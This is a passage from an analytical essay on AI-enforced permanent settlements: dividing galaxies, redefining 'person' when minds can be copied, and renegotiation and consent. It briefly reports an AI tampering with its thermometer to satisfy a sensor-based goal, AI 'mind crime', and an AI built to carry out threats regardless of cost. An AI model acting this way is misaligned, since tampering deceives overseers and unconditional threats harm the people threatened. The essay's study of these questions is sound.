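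Suppose A gets the nearest 10 billion galaxies and B gets everything beyond them. If galaxies are spread evenly, the border is about 13.1 billion light years away. Now suppose the true limit of reachable space turns out to be 15 billion light years away instead of 16.5 billion. A still has its 10 billion galaxies, but the 9% error in distance has halved B's share to about 5 billion. If spacecraft could average no more than 79% of the speed of light, they would never reach B's share.

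The parties could avoid this by cutting the sphere in half through its center, so that both would gain or lose together when the limit moved. They would have good reason to, because the limit depends on dark energy, the unknown thing that makes the expansion accelerate. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets w at exactly −1 for all time. Ord explains that any constant value between −1 and −1/3 would give roughly similar results, with a finite number of galaxies in reach, while a value outside that range would make the future very different.

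When he wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the oldest light in the universe, these results favoured dark energy that changes over time, at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, a signal that strong would have about a one in 500 chance of appearing. Adding observations of exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue used.

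Physicists usually ask for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. Later in 2025, researchers recalibrated the catalogue behind the highest figure, which fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. The evidence is suggestive but could still weaken further.

If DESI's result holds up, dark energy has been weakening for the last few billion years. In the combination of data that gave the strongest signal, w is now about −0.75, which still makes the expansion accelerate. The team's formula describes the past but is a poor guide to the far future. If dark energy kept weakening until the expansion permanently stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies people could eventually reach. B's leftovers would then be worth far more than A's 10 billion.

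The parties are under pressure to sign early because they are rivals, but physics doesn't require them to divide the galaxies before cosmologists have settled this. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, but there are so many that waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of them.

### Equal shares of what?

A count of galaxies is a poor measure of wealth because galaxies vary hugely in size. Ord warns that astronomers may find many more small, faint ones, which would raise the total and make the average galaxy smaller and fainter. If most of these turned up in A's half, an enforcer ordered to keep the counts equal would have to transfer galaxies to B, even though A would have no more usable matter than people had assumed.

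The parties might divide usable energy instead, but the amount depends on technology. Stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) list what a civilisation could reach with probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light. The thin gas between galaxies has about 17 times the mass of the stars, and dark matter has about 100 times. Nobody knows how to use either. If someone learned to use the gas, an equal division of starlight could become a very unequal division of energy. Ord adds that energy from dark energy would far exceed all other sources if people could ever extract it, but Sandberg and colleagues think it is unusable in principle.

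Many parties would want the energy mainly for computation, especially if most future minds ran on computers. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a unit of energy supports more computation in a colder universe. Many computing operations have no minimum energy requirement, but a computer has to erase information to correct its errors. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore halves the minimum energy needed.

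Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years its temperature will reach a floor some 10³⁰ times lower, so a civilisation that waited until then could in theory perform 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used then, would power more computation than the whole observable universe would today. The practical gain would be much smaller, because at the lowest temperatures a computer would need around 10¹⁷ years to cool down after erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to compute at a hundred-millionth of a degree, which still implies a gain of a few hundred million times.

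Suppose 20 galaxies contain 1,000 units of usable energy. Ten large galaxies hold 99 units each and ten small ones hold 1 unit each. A wants to use its energy now, and each unit gives it one unit of computation. B is willing to wait 150 billion years, by which time, according to Ord, space will be about 6,000 times colder.

| What the parties share equally | A's energy and computation | B's energy | B's computation if waiting pays | B's computation if it doesn't |
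|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, with A taking the large ones | 990 | 10 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Energy | 500 | 500 | 3,000,000 | 500 |
| Computation, assuming that waiting pays | 999.83 | 0.17 | 999.83 | 0.17 |

Each rule gives equal shares when measured in its own unit and very unequal shares when measured in at least one other. The last rule is the most dangerous for B, which would accept 1/6,000 of the energy because of a claim about thermodynamics.

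That claim probably doesn't justify waiting. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered state. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a computer must dump its disorder into the background of space, where the temperature determines how much energy this takes. Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe is full of objects hotter or colder than their surroundings, and that these can absorb the disorder instead. A civilisation could do this now without giving up any later gain from the cold.

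Sandberg and colleagues had noted that erasing information could use up something other than energy, but thought that creating a reserve of it would take work unless one already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues reply that nature has plenty. They find that waiting helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has run it down to a uniform temperature. They also warn that their model treats the background of space as infinite, and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides' conclusions.

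Their argument implies that things a settlement might leave out are more valuable than they seem. As space cools, even lifeless matter at a uniform temperature becomes useful, because a civilisation can exploit the temperature difference between it and the background. Parties that divided the stars and left the cold gas to whoever wanted it might be giving away something they would later fight over.

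### What would an enforcer have done?

The kings of Spain and Portugal changed the division in the Treaty of Tordesillas by signing new treaties, Zaragoza and Madrid, without using any amendment procedure in the original. An enforcer that nobody could remove would have held them to the original terms and blocked both new treaties. If it could measure longitude, it would have stopped Portuguese settlers at about 46.6 degrees west, almost exactly the longitude of São Paulo, and closed most of modern Brazil to them. But the Guaraní would have escaped the expulsion that the Madrid treaty ordered.

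In Asia, the enforcer would have had no text to apply. It could have left the two crowns to fight over the Moluccas, or extended the line around the globe, which would have given Portugal the islands without payment and the Philippines as well. The founders would have had to tell it in advance how to fill such gaps, and in 1494 they didn't know this gap existed. They would also have had to decide whether it should restrain other countries. If it restrained only Spain and Portugal, the Dutch, French and English would have been free to take what those two could not, but restraining everyone would have forced the two crowns' bargain on the rest of the world.

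An AI enforcing the Colorado River Compact's allocations would have let the reservoirs drain. By October 2026, Lake Mead was at 27% of capacity and Lake Powell at 22%, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*. Yet each basin has been using less than the 7.5 million acre-feet that the Compact assigns it, so the AI would have had no violation to stop until deliveries fell short.

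An AI enforcing the 1922 compact would have needed to know which basin's reading of it to follow. Under the Lower Basin's reading, it would have started shutting off farms and towns upstream in 2026, however much that harmed them. Under the Upper Basin's, it would have left Arizona, California and Nevada to manage with whatever water came down the river. The states still have some reason to bargain, because neither basin can be sure how the Supreme Court would rule. If the AI had settled the question in 1922, the basin it favoured would have had little reason to give up any water now.

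## What happens when a concept such as "person" stops fitting the world?

The states on the Colorado River disagree about what a clause requires, but they agree on what water is. Over millions of years, the parties to a settlement could lose even that kind of agreement. An ontological shift is a change in the best account of what exists, after which the concepts in a settlement's terms no longer refer to anything definite. The word "person" is especially vulnerable to such a shift because a settlement would probably use it to define both who gets a share and whom its bans protect.

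### One person or 901?

Suppose a hundred people each hold 1% of some resource under a rule of equal shares per person. One of them scans her brain and runs 900 copies of it on computers. Each copy remembers her childhood and remembers signing the settlement. If copies count as persons, she and her copies are 901 of 1,000 persons and together hold 90.1% of the resource, while everyone else's share drops to 0.1%. If she and her copies must instead split her original 1%, each of them holds about 0.0011%.

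The two readings agree on every case the drafters knew. Before anyone could copy a mind, counting bodies, sets of memories or signatories all gave a total of a hundred. The negotiating records wouldn't settle which reading is right, because nobody had a reason to choose between them. Identical twins are the nearest precedent, and each twin gets a full vote, but nobody can create 900 twins shortly before an election, as they could with copies.

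*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why this could quickly become urgent. Given enough computers, the population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in centuries. If digital minds had the same right to a basic income as humans, this growth would force the equal payment below what a human needs to survive. A footnote leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

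*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that people would change their own rules if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably demand a deposit from parents or set quotas. Someone who could duplicate herself might have to share her vote with her duplicates. The paper concludes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their production or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

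One of their own suggestions depends heavily on how many minds count as people. They think there is a plausible case for giving everybody at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For today's eight billion people, this would take less than 0.001% of the total. If every copy of a mind qualified, a quadrillion minds would use up everything, and a single mind could reach that number by doubling 50 times.

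A critic of the property rights in *AI 2040* proposed in 2026 that clones of an entity should count as part of that entity. This would stop the copier in the example from gaining anything. Bostrom and Shulman offer an argument that supports the proposal. We hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two fresh copies of a mind may be more alike than a person and her younger self, so related copies might reasonably share rights and responsibilities.

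That argument weakens as the copies lead separate lives. After a thousand years, one of them might have little in common with the other 900 and still be living on 1/901 of a share because of something her original did. If copies earn nothing, the copier can also evade the rule by designing new minds that are not copies but reliably agree with her. The critic answered that forcibly aligning one's offspring would probably violate the universal rights in the *AI 2040* code. The rule for counting persons would then depend on another clause about what people may do to persons.

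### What would a ban on torture cover?

The *AI 2040* code bans torture and slavery, but its supplement leaves the exact bounds of both bans open. A side note raises the questions of what exactly a negatively valenced experience is (one that feels bad to whoever has it) and whether anything could excuse it, such as being necessary for a strongly positive life.

The drafters could easily apply the ban to a human prisoner, but they would have much more trouble with simple software. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree, although those theories may be wrong. They also think that some existing kinds of learning program, placed in a virtual body, could pass most behavioural tests for pain in animals, such as cradling an injured limb. If the ban covered such programs, much ordinary software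 training might count as torture, but if it excluded them and they could suffer, it would not stop anyone from hurting them in enormous numbers.

An AI might also create conscious beings inside its own thoughts and abuse them there, which Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime". They see nothing wrong with a contented digital actor playing a character in pain, but the performance could be a crime if the actor got into the role by creating an inner character that really suffered. To detect mind crime, they suggest an inspector that would have full access to private computers and forget everything after reporting whether a crime is taking place, though it would still need a definition of the crime.

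A ban on slavery depends on consent, but a designer can make a mind that consents. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think informed consent is not always enough. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to the work.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that this still pictures AI systems as bigger or smaller humans. People formed their ideas of consent and exploitation among evolved animals, which hate being coerced. The comment imagines a political campaign that trains bots to argue on social media, and the bots keep posting after the campaign loses the election. Silencing a person is bad, but much less bad than cutting off her air. A mind shaped by a billion rounds of training to write political messages might feel as if it were suffocating when it couldn't post, so a right to free speech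 is a poor guide to what anyone owes it.

One of the outline's two writers replied that arguing by analogy probably does work poorly here, but arguing from first principles might be at least as error-prone. Drafters would have to use one or the other, and a permanent ban would preserve any errors they made.

These bans also affect the division of resources. Suppose A and B each hold 50 units, and B uses 40 to run a workforce of minds designed to want nothing but their work. If the ban on slavery covers these minds, B may have to hand those 40 units to them or shut the operation down. If the ban doesn't cover them, A competes with a rival whose labour is almost free.

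### Translating an old goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) treats a concept that no longer fits the world as a technical problem. An AI's goal can take the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world that the AI's model recognises. If the AI adopts a better model with different states, the function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc's example is an AI that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The AI then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

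One way to avoid this problem is to define the AI's goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model of the world it uses. De Blanc rejects this because programmers care about the temperature of the room, not the thermometer reading, and an AI with such a goal might tamper with the thermometer. He instead looks for a way to translate the goal from the AI's old model into its new one.

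De Blanc constructs a map φ from the new set of states, O₁, to the old set, O₀. The AI evaluates a new state s by translating it with φ and applying the old utility function U, which gives U(φ(s)). The map can be probabilistic. If s corresponds to one old state with probability 70% and to another with probability 30%, its utility is the weighted average of theirs.

To find a good φ, de Blanc also constructs a map back from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse. He chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. If Tˣ is the table of chances that action x leads from one state to another, he wants

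φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

for every action. In words, start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what the action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Translated states should also predict the right sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total.

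He tested this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The AI therefore still heads for the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If A had owned the two cells on the left and B the two on the right, the same map would have given them about two and a half cells each.

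The extra cell was easy to deal with because it was exactly halfway along. Now suppose the old model sorts all beings into two states, person and tool, and the new one has three: human, copy and machine. No being ever changes state, and the sensors give the same reading for all of them. Everyone accepts that a human translates as a person and a machine as a tool, so the only question is how to translate a copy.

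In a case this simple, you can calculate de Blanc's measure by translating each state into the other model and back, then multiplying together the chances of returning to the original state. The best pair of maps has the highest product. The table shows the results for three translations of the copy, each paired with its best return map.

| A copy translates as | Human returns as human | Copy returns as copy | Machine returns as machine | Each old state returns as itself | Product |
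|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A tool | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Either, with equal chances | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

If a copy translates as a person, "person" must translate back as either a human or a copy, so each is recovered only half the time. If a copy translates as a tool, the same happens to copies and machines. The two translations tie for the best score, but the first gives the copier's lineage 90.1% of the resource and the second gives the copies nothing. The compromise of counting a copy as half a person scores much worse and still gives the lineage 82%. These maps sort beings one at a time, so they can't represent the reading in which all 901 members of the lineage share one claim.

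The choice of sensors can break the tie. A sensor that tests whether a being can hold a conversation would class the copy as a person, while one that tests for living tissue would class it as a tool. With both sensors, the copy produces a combination of readings that the old model treats as impossible, so every translation fails equally. If the old model allows each sensor the same small error rate, the two translations tie again. The engineers who choose the sensors could therefore decide who owns most of the resource without realizing it.

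De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it covers only one class of models and is impractical for large ones. Faster computers would not remove the tie, because his criterion compares how things behave and appear, while the parties disagree about who deserves a share.

### Why most old words survive

Most concepts survive a scientific revolution largely intact. People who learn that apples are made of atoms go on eating them, and physicists who adopt a new theory usually learn at the same time how it relates to the old one. Wei Dai, who questioned how *AI 2040* treats philosophy, is less sure that this solves the problem. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), he writes that we have little idea how to translate our values into a new model. He thinks that in practice we keep the old picture of the world and consult the new physics only where we need it. He counts the nature of selfishness,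 pleasure and pain among the unresolved cases. *Ontological Crises* (2018) argues that writers on the subject usually pick examples in which it is fairly obvious what people would want, and describes one in which it isn't; copying a person seems to be among these harder cases.

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that a translation is still guaranteed under certain conditions, in the sense that one agent can be sure its concepts are functions of another's. Roughly, it must be possible to work out the concept from separate parts of the evidence, and the concept must account for what those parts have in common. If these conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee.

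"Person" used to meet that standard well. A body, a set of memories and a signature on the settlement all identified the same individual. After the copying, the original body belongs to one individual, but the memories belong to 901. The theorem therefore does little to help the parties, because the evidence now conflicts on the point they dispute.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines translation more narrowly. In the paper, an ontology gives each possible course of events a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. A linear ontology translation is a fixed linear formula that correctly converts one such list into another for every course of events. An AI with much finer concepts than ours might be able to recover our features this way. But the definition only works if the human list is already complete, and "number of persons" has no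 agreed value once someone has made 900 copies.

The parties would also have less shared experience to draw on. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a dictionary entry is enough to translate a word when both sides know the thing it refers to. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one means describing its anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals. Most of a copy's memories would be ordinary human ones, but no human knows what it is like to be one of 901.

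An early definition of "person" might shape the minds it is meant to count. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, writes that AI systems don't need to tie their sense of self to a single running instance, but might come to do so because humans are shaping them to resemble humans. A settlement that paid a share to each separate self would give people a reason to build minds that think of themselves as separate.

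### Four ways to apply a broken term

When a term no longer fits the world, the enforcer could use the closest existing category, counting copies as persons because they resemble persons more than anything else in the old vocabulary. The settlement then keeps working without any new decision. But somebody has to define resemblance, and a party that knows the definition can build beings that only just satisfy it. LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* adds that shifts in an AI's concepts could go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

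It could instead preserve the term's function, which depends on what equal shares were for. If the purpose was to stop any signatory from outgrowing the others, the lineage should keep 1%. If the purpose was to give every being the same length of life, the answer depends on how much energy each being needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, so a digital mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. The 900 copies would then need as much energy as 7.5 humans. Together with the original, who is still biological, they would get 8.5 parts out of 107.5, or 7.9%. The drafters may well have wanted both, since they had no need to choose until someone made copies.

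Freezing the old reading of "person" would restrict shares to the hundred people who counted when the parties signed. An AI whose goals and world model used one fixed vocabulary might do this by default. It would describe every discovery in the old terms, or grow steadily more confused. Freezing is predictable and removes the profit from copying, but it leaves 900 minds with no claim, although they may be as capable of suffering as the signatories. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, as a test of fairness, that two beings with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status however they came to exist. They accept that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and limits on the political power of mass-produced copies could be justified. Leaving the copies with nothing to live on would be much harder to defend.

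The old reading also has gaps. If the original dies, each of her 900 copies can claim to be the surviving signatory, and nobody had to decide before whether a person could live on as copies after her body died. A strict list of names would avoid the question, but it would also exclude children born after the signing.

Finally, the enforcer could suspend the term and pay each party only the share it is due under every reading. In this example, the lineage is due at least 1% and each of the other 99 people at least 0.1%, so the enforcer would pay out 10.9% and hold back 89.1%. The copier would still have her 1%, but everyone else would lose nine-tenths of their income. Anyone able to make copies could do this to the others at will and then offer to settle.

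| Response | Copier's lineage | Each of the other 99 | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest translation: copies are persons | 90.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Function: equal length of life | 7.9% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Function: no signatory outgrows the rest | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Freeze: only the original hundred count | 1%, all for the original | 1% | 0% |
| Suspend the disputed part | 1% | 0.1% | 89.1% |

No row in the table is neutral. Even the rows that leave the other 99 people with 1%, which may look like no change, put the whole burden of the new situation on the copies. As with the choice between galaxies and energy as a unit, the parties can call a rule equal and still disagree about almost everything it distributes. Choosing a translation divides the resource again, whether a court, voters or the enforcer makes the choice.

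The parties could choose a response before signing, while nobody knows who will make copies first. They might then treat the choice as insurance and settle on something moderate, such as an equal length of life. This works only if they can foresee the shift and are equally ignorant about who will benefit. If A were ten years ahead in brain scanning, it would argue for counting copies as persons, while B would argue for a frozen list. A would also have good moral arguments for its position.

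Bostrom and Shulman expect that AI could enforce permanent treaties, but they advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. Fixing the definition of "person" could be such a choice. If only the original hundred counted, the copies would have the strongest reason to change the definition but no standing to ask for a change. If copies counted and the settlement gave each person a vote, the copies and their original would hold 901 of the 1,000 votes on whether to change it back.

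## If every party must consent, which mistakes can be corrected?

Under the most cautious revision clause, the enforcer accepts any change that every party approves and rejects all others. This clause would have let Spain and Portugal replace the Tordesillas line with the borders in the Treaty of Madrid. Nobody has to decide what counts as a mistake, because the parties can change a term for any reason.

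The case for this clause is that no party has to accept a change that it believes would make it worse off. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* defends early deals in the same way: if an arrangement improves every party's prospects as that party sees them and hurts nobody else, there is a strong reason to allow it. The clause also leaves little room for capture, which is the use of a revision clause to take a larger share instead of correcting a mistake, because a party that has grown stronger since signing still needs the others' approval.

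Contract law works in much the same way. In a New York case of 1919, Justice Cardozo set aside a clause that barred any later change to a contract, writing that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other". Courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses because they see them as violating freedom of contract (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, *Mediated Renegotiation*, 2025). An AI enforcer wouldn't have to follow the courts, so the founders of a settlement could choose whether to make such a clause binding.

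Consent protects the parties from each other, but a party can still approve something it later regrets, as many Russians did when they sold their privatization vouchers. A government can also sign away things its citizens value.

### Who would vote for a correction?

Corrections to wasteful terms should pass. For example, A and B would both vote to lift the mistaken ban on solar collectors, since each would gain 10 units.

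A mistake that favors one party will usually survive, because that party can veto the correction. The states on the Colorado River are stuck with their water-sharing terms for much the same reason.

B might try to include the correction in a larger deal. Suppose the settlement contains both the ban on collectors and the surveying error that gave A 70 units and B 30, and lifting the ban would add 20 units. If A and B split the new units evenly, they end up with 80 and 40. Even if A let B have all 20, B would have only 50 to A's 70. The parties bargain from the mistaken division, so the mistake affects their later deals too.

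A correction to terms that harm outsiders may never come to a vote. The victims have no right to propose one, and A and B have no selfish reason to, since each would lose 5 units. Unless the victims can afford to pay both parties, they depend on the conscience of A or B. If A cared enough about the victims to bear its own loss and pay B a little over 5 units, B would have no selfish reason to object.

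### Why would anyone keep a wasteful term?

Lifting the ban on collectors is easy because both parties gain without paying each other. Many corrections will help one party and hurt another, so the winner will have to compensate the loser. The amount depends on facts that each side may keep to itself.

A clause might bar B from an orbit near A's territory. If it were lifted, A would lose between 0 and 20 units and B would gain between 0 and 20, with every amount equally likely. Each party knows only its own figure. Whenever B's gain is larger than A's loss, some payment from B to A would leave both better off, but A has reason to exaggerate its loss and B to understate its gain.

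*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that when a buyer and a seller of a single item can each refuse to take part, and neither knows what the item is worth to the other, no bargaining procedure can, without outside money, produce a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The proof assumes that each cares only about their average gain. It also assumes that the two values are independent and that each could fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's.

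In the orbit example, the best possible procedure lifts the clause only if B's gain exceeds A's loss by at least 5 units. In one such procedure, both parties name a price at the same time. If B offers at least as much as A asks, the clause is lifted and B pays A the midpoint. Suppose A would lose 8 units and B would gain 12. If both bargain as well as they can, A asks for about 10.3 and B offers about 9.7, so the clause stays. Lifting it for a payment of 10 would have left each of them 2 units better off.

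On these assumptions, about 44% of worthwhile changes fail. These are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gains. In this example, hidden information therefore keeps the parties from correcting many small mistakes, but they usually correct large ones.

A fixed price sometimes works better. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a case where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing captures every possible gain, but this is no longer guaranteed if there is even a small chance of values in between. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that hidden information destroys at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The founders could put a price list in the settlement, but they would have to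 guess what each change might be worth thousands of years later.

Outside money could also close the gap. The orbit example would need a subsidy of about 3.3 units per negotiation, which is as much as the average negotiation could gain. An enforcer could pay this from its own reserve, but the reserve would have to come out of somebody's share. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites earlier work showing that a third party who knows neither side's figure can make fully efficient trade possible if the expected gains are large.

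It also cites many studies showing that markets become nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. That helps little here, because a change to a settlement usually applies to all the parties at once, and B can't find another A. Economists call something shared in this way a public good, and Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a similar impossibility result for public goods.

More parties also mean more vetoes. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* notes that in a collective deal any one person can hold out for better terms, and that coordination gets harder as the number of people grows. Suppose a correction would bring ten parties 100 units in total. Each knows that the change can't pass without its vote, so each might ask for 15 units instead of an equal share of 10. Their demands would then add up to 150 units, and the correction would fail.

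Changes can fail even if nobody is greedy. If each party has an independent 95% chance of approving a good change, two parties will pass it 90% of the time, 20 parties 36% of the time, and 100 parties less than 1% of the time. If a party dies out without a successor, nobody can give its consent, so the founders need a rule for replacing it.

Requiring unanimity removes one reason for people to copy themselves. Under majority rule, the 900 copies that one woman made of herself would control the vote. Under unanimity, they give her no extra power to block changes, because she already had a veto. But if the copies count as parties, any copy that has come to disagree with her can block a change that she and everyone else want.

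A party may also refuse a good change because it fears the next one. Even if the next change would normally need its consent too, this fear makes sense when the first change weakens the party's veto or its bargaining position. Suppose some solar collectors are dangerous, so B proposes to replace the ban with a safety board that decides by majority. A would go from 50 units to 60, but the board could later restrict A's collectors and leave it with 30. If A thinks the chance of this is above one in three, it does better on average to keep the mistaken ban.

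### Forgiving a breach

The parties can also agree to drop a term that was working as intended. An enforcer might discover some breaches only after they happen, so a settlement will probably need penalties. Say A and B have 50 units each, and A can secretly mine B's territory and take 10 units. As a penalty, the enforcer would shut down a power station they share, and each would lose 20 units. Cheating would leave A with 40 units instead of 50, so it shouldn't cheat.

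But after A has cheated, enforcing the penalty would leave A with 40 units and B with 20, while waiving it would leave them with 60 and 40. Both prefer the waiver, and the enforcer has to accept any change that both approve. If A foresees this, the penalty won't deter A from cheating.

The outcome depends on whom the penalty hurts. In the table, the parties split any savings from a waiver equally, with one paying the other if necessary.

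| Penalty for taking 10 units | If the parties can't waive it | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| Costs A 20 and B 20 | A 40, B 20 | A 60, B 40 |
| Costs A 30 and B nothing | A 30, B 40 | A 45, B 55 |
| A pays B 20 | A 40, B 60 | A 40, B 60 |

The first penalty no longer deters A at all. The second still deters A because B can demand 15 units for consenting to a waiver, but A now loses only 5 units by cheating instead of 20. The third deters A as much as before, since B would only lose units by agreeing to a waiver.

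The third penalty is renegotiation-proof, meaning the parties never reach a point where they would all rather do something else. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study this idea in games that two players repeat indefinitely, where each can see what the other has done. In the usual theory, the players can cooperate because each threatens to stop cooperating forever if the other cheats. Farrell and Maskin doubt this threat because it hurts the player who carries it out. If both players believe that cooperation can work, they will probably overlook one lapse and resume cooperating.

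They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to follow one course when another course it contains would be better for both. Their main theorem is that players who care enough about the future can sustain an outcome if each of them can be punished for cheating in a way that suits the punisher. During the punishment, the punisher must do at least as well as before, and the cheat must do worse than before, even by cheating again. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

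The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, shows how such a punishment can work. After cheating, a player must cooperate for a while as the other takes advantage. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that if the players are patient enough, punishments that profit the punisher can sustain any feasible outcome in which neither does worse than it could guarantee itself. This disproved Farrell's earlier conjecture that no cooperation in this game would survive renegotiation.

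An enforcer that controls the division could easily impose this sort of penalty by moving units from A to B. But B would then gain whenever the enforcer found A in breach, so B would have a reason to provoke A or falsely accuse it. If the penalty were mistaken, for instance because it punished A for damage that a solar flare had caused, B would veto the correction, just as it would refuse to waive a penalty that A deserved.

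Threats against outsiders can fail for the same reason as penalties that hurt both parties. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep competitors out of its market. If the firm and its workers have the same information and can rewrite the contract after a competitor arrives, the contract deters nobody. Likewise, A and B might promise to attack any newcomer that claims a nearby star, then vote to drop the promise because they would lose more in the war than the star is worth. This could be good for outsiders, but Dewatripont also finds that private information can help the contracting parties commit against outsiders, even though it usually hurts them when they want to share risk.

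### Paying for care that nobody can see

Renegotiation can also undermine a reward. Suppose A stores dangerous self-copying machines, and the enforcer can tell whether one escapes but not how careful A was. B pays A 64 units if none escapes and 16 if one does. The chance that none escapes is 90% if A takes care and 50% if it doesn't. A's utility is the square root of the payment, so it dislikes risk, and taking care lowers its utility by 1. A's expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 6.6 if it takes care and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 if it doesn't, so it takes care.

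Once A has done the work, but before anyone knows whether a machine has escaped, the risk in A's pay no longer gives it any incentive. B will pay 59.2 units on average. It could offer a flat 58.5 instead, which A would prefer to the gamble. But A would get the same 58.5 if it had been careless, so if it expects the offer, it has no reason to take care.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, analysed this problem for an employer and a worker whose effort the employer can't observe. They found that the employer can get the worker to make a high effort only some of the time, which leaves the employer unsure what new contract to offer. The result depends on who proposes the new contract. According to Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, two later papers found that the original contract can survive if the worker makes the offer.

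Attar and colleagues propose a way to stop such offers with a mediator, a role that an AI enforcer could play. If B offers A a new contract, A reports it privately to the mediator. The mediator then makes A's original terms either better or worse at random and tells only A which. A keeps the original contract if it has improved and takes B's offer if it has worsened. Attar and colleagues set the odds and amounts so that B would lose on average by making an offer, and so doesn't make one. This restores the reward for care, but it could also discourage B from proposing an honest correction.

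### Consent obtained by threats

The guarantee that no party loses by its own judgment is incomplete, because loss is measured against what would happen without the change, and another party may be able to make that outcome worse.

Suppose A and B have 50 units each and can do as they like within their own territory. A's people treasure a ringed planet in B's half. B would lose 5 units by destroying it, and A would find its destruction as bad as losing 20. B says it will destroy the planet unless A approves an amendment that gives B another 10 units. A would rather lose 10 than 20, so it agrees. Both parties have consented, so the enforcer changes the division to 40 for A and 60 for B.

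A could refuse B's demand, since B would gain nothing by then spending 5 units to destroy the planet. But B could give the decision to an AI system built to carry out the threat anyway, like the retaliation systems that rivals might use to deter each other. B might also destroy one planet to make its next threat more believable. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* predicts that bargains will depend more on threats and outside options once the parties know how strong each of them is.

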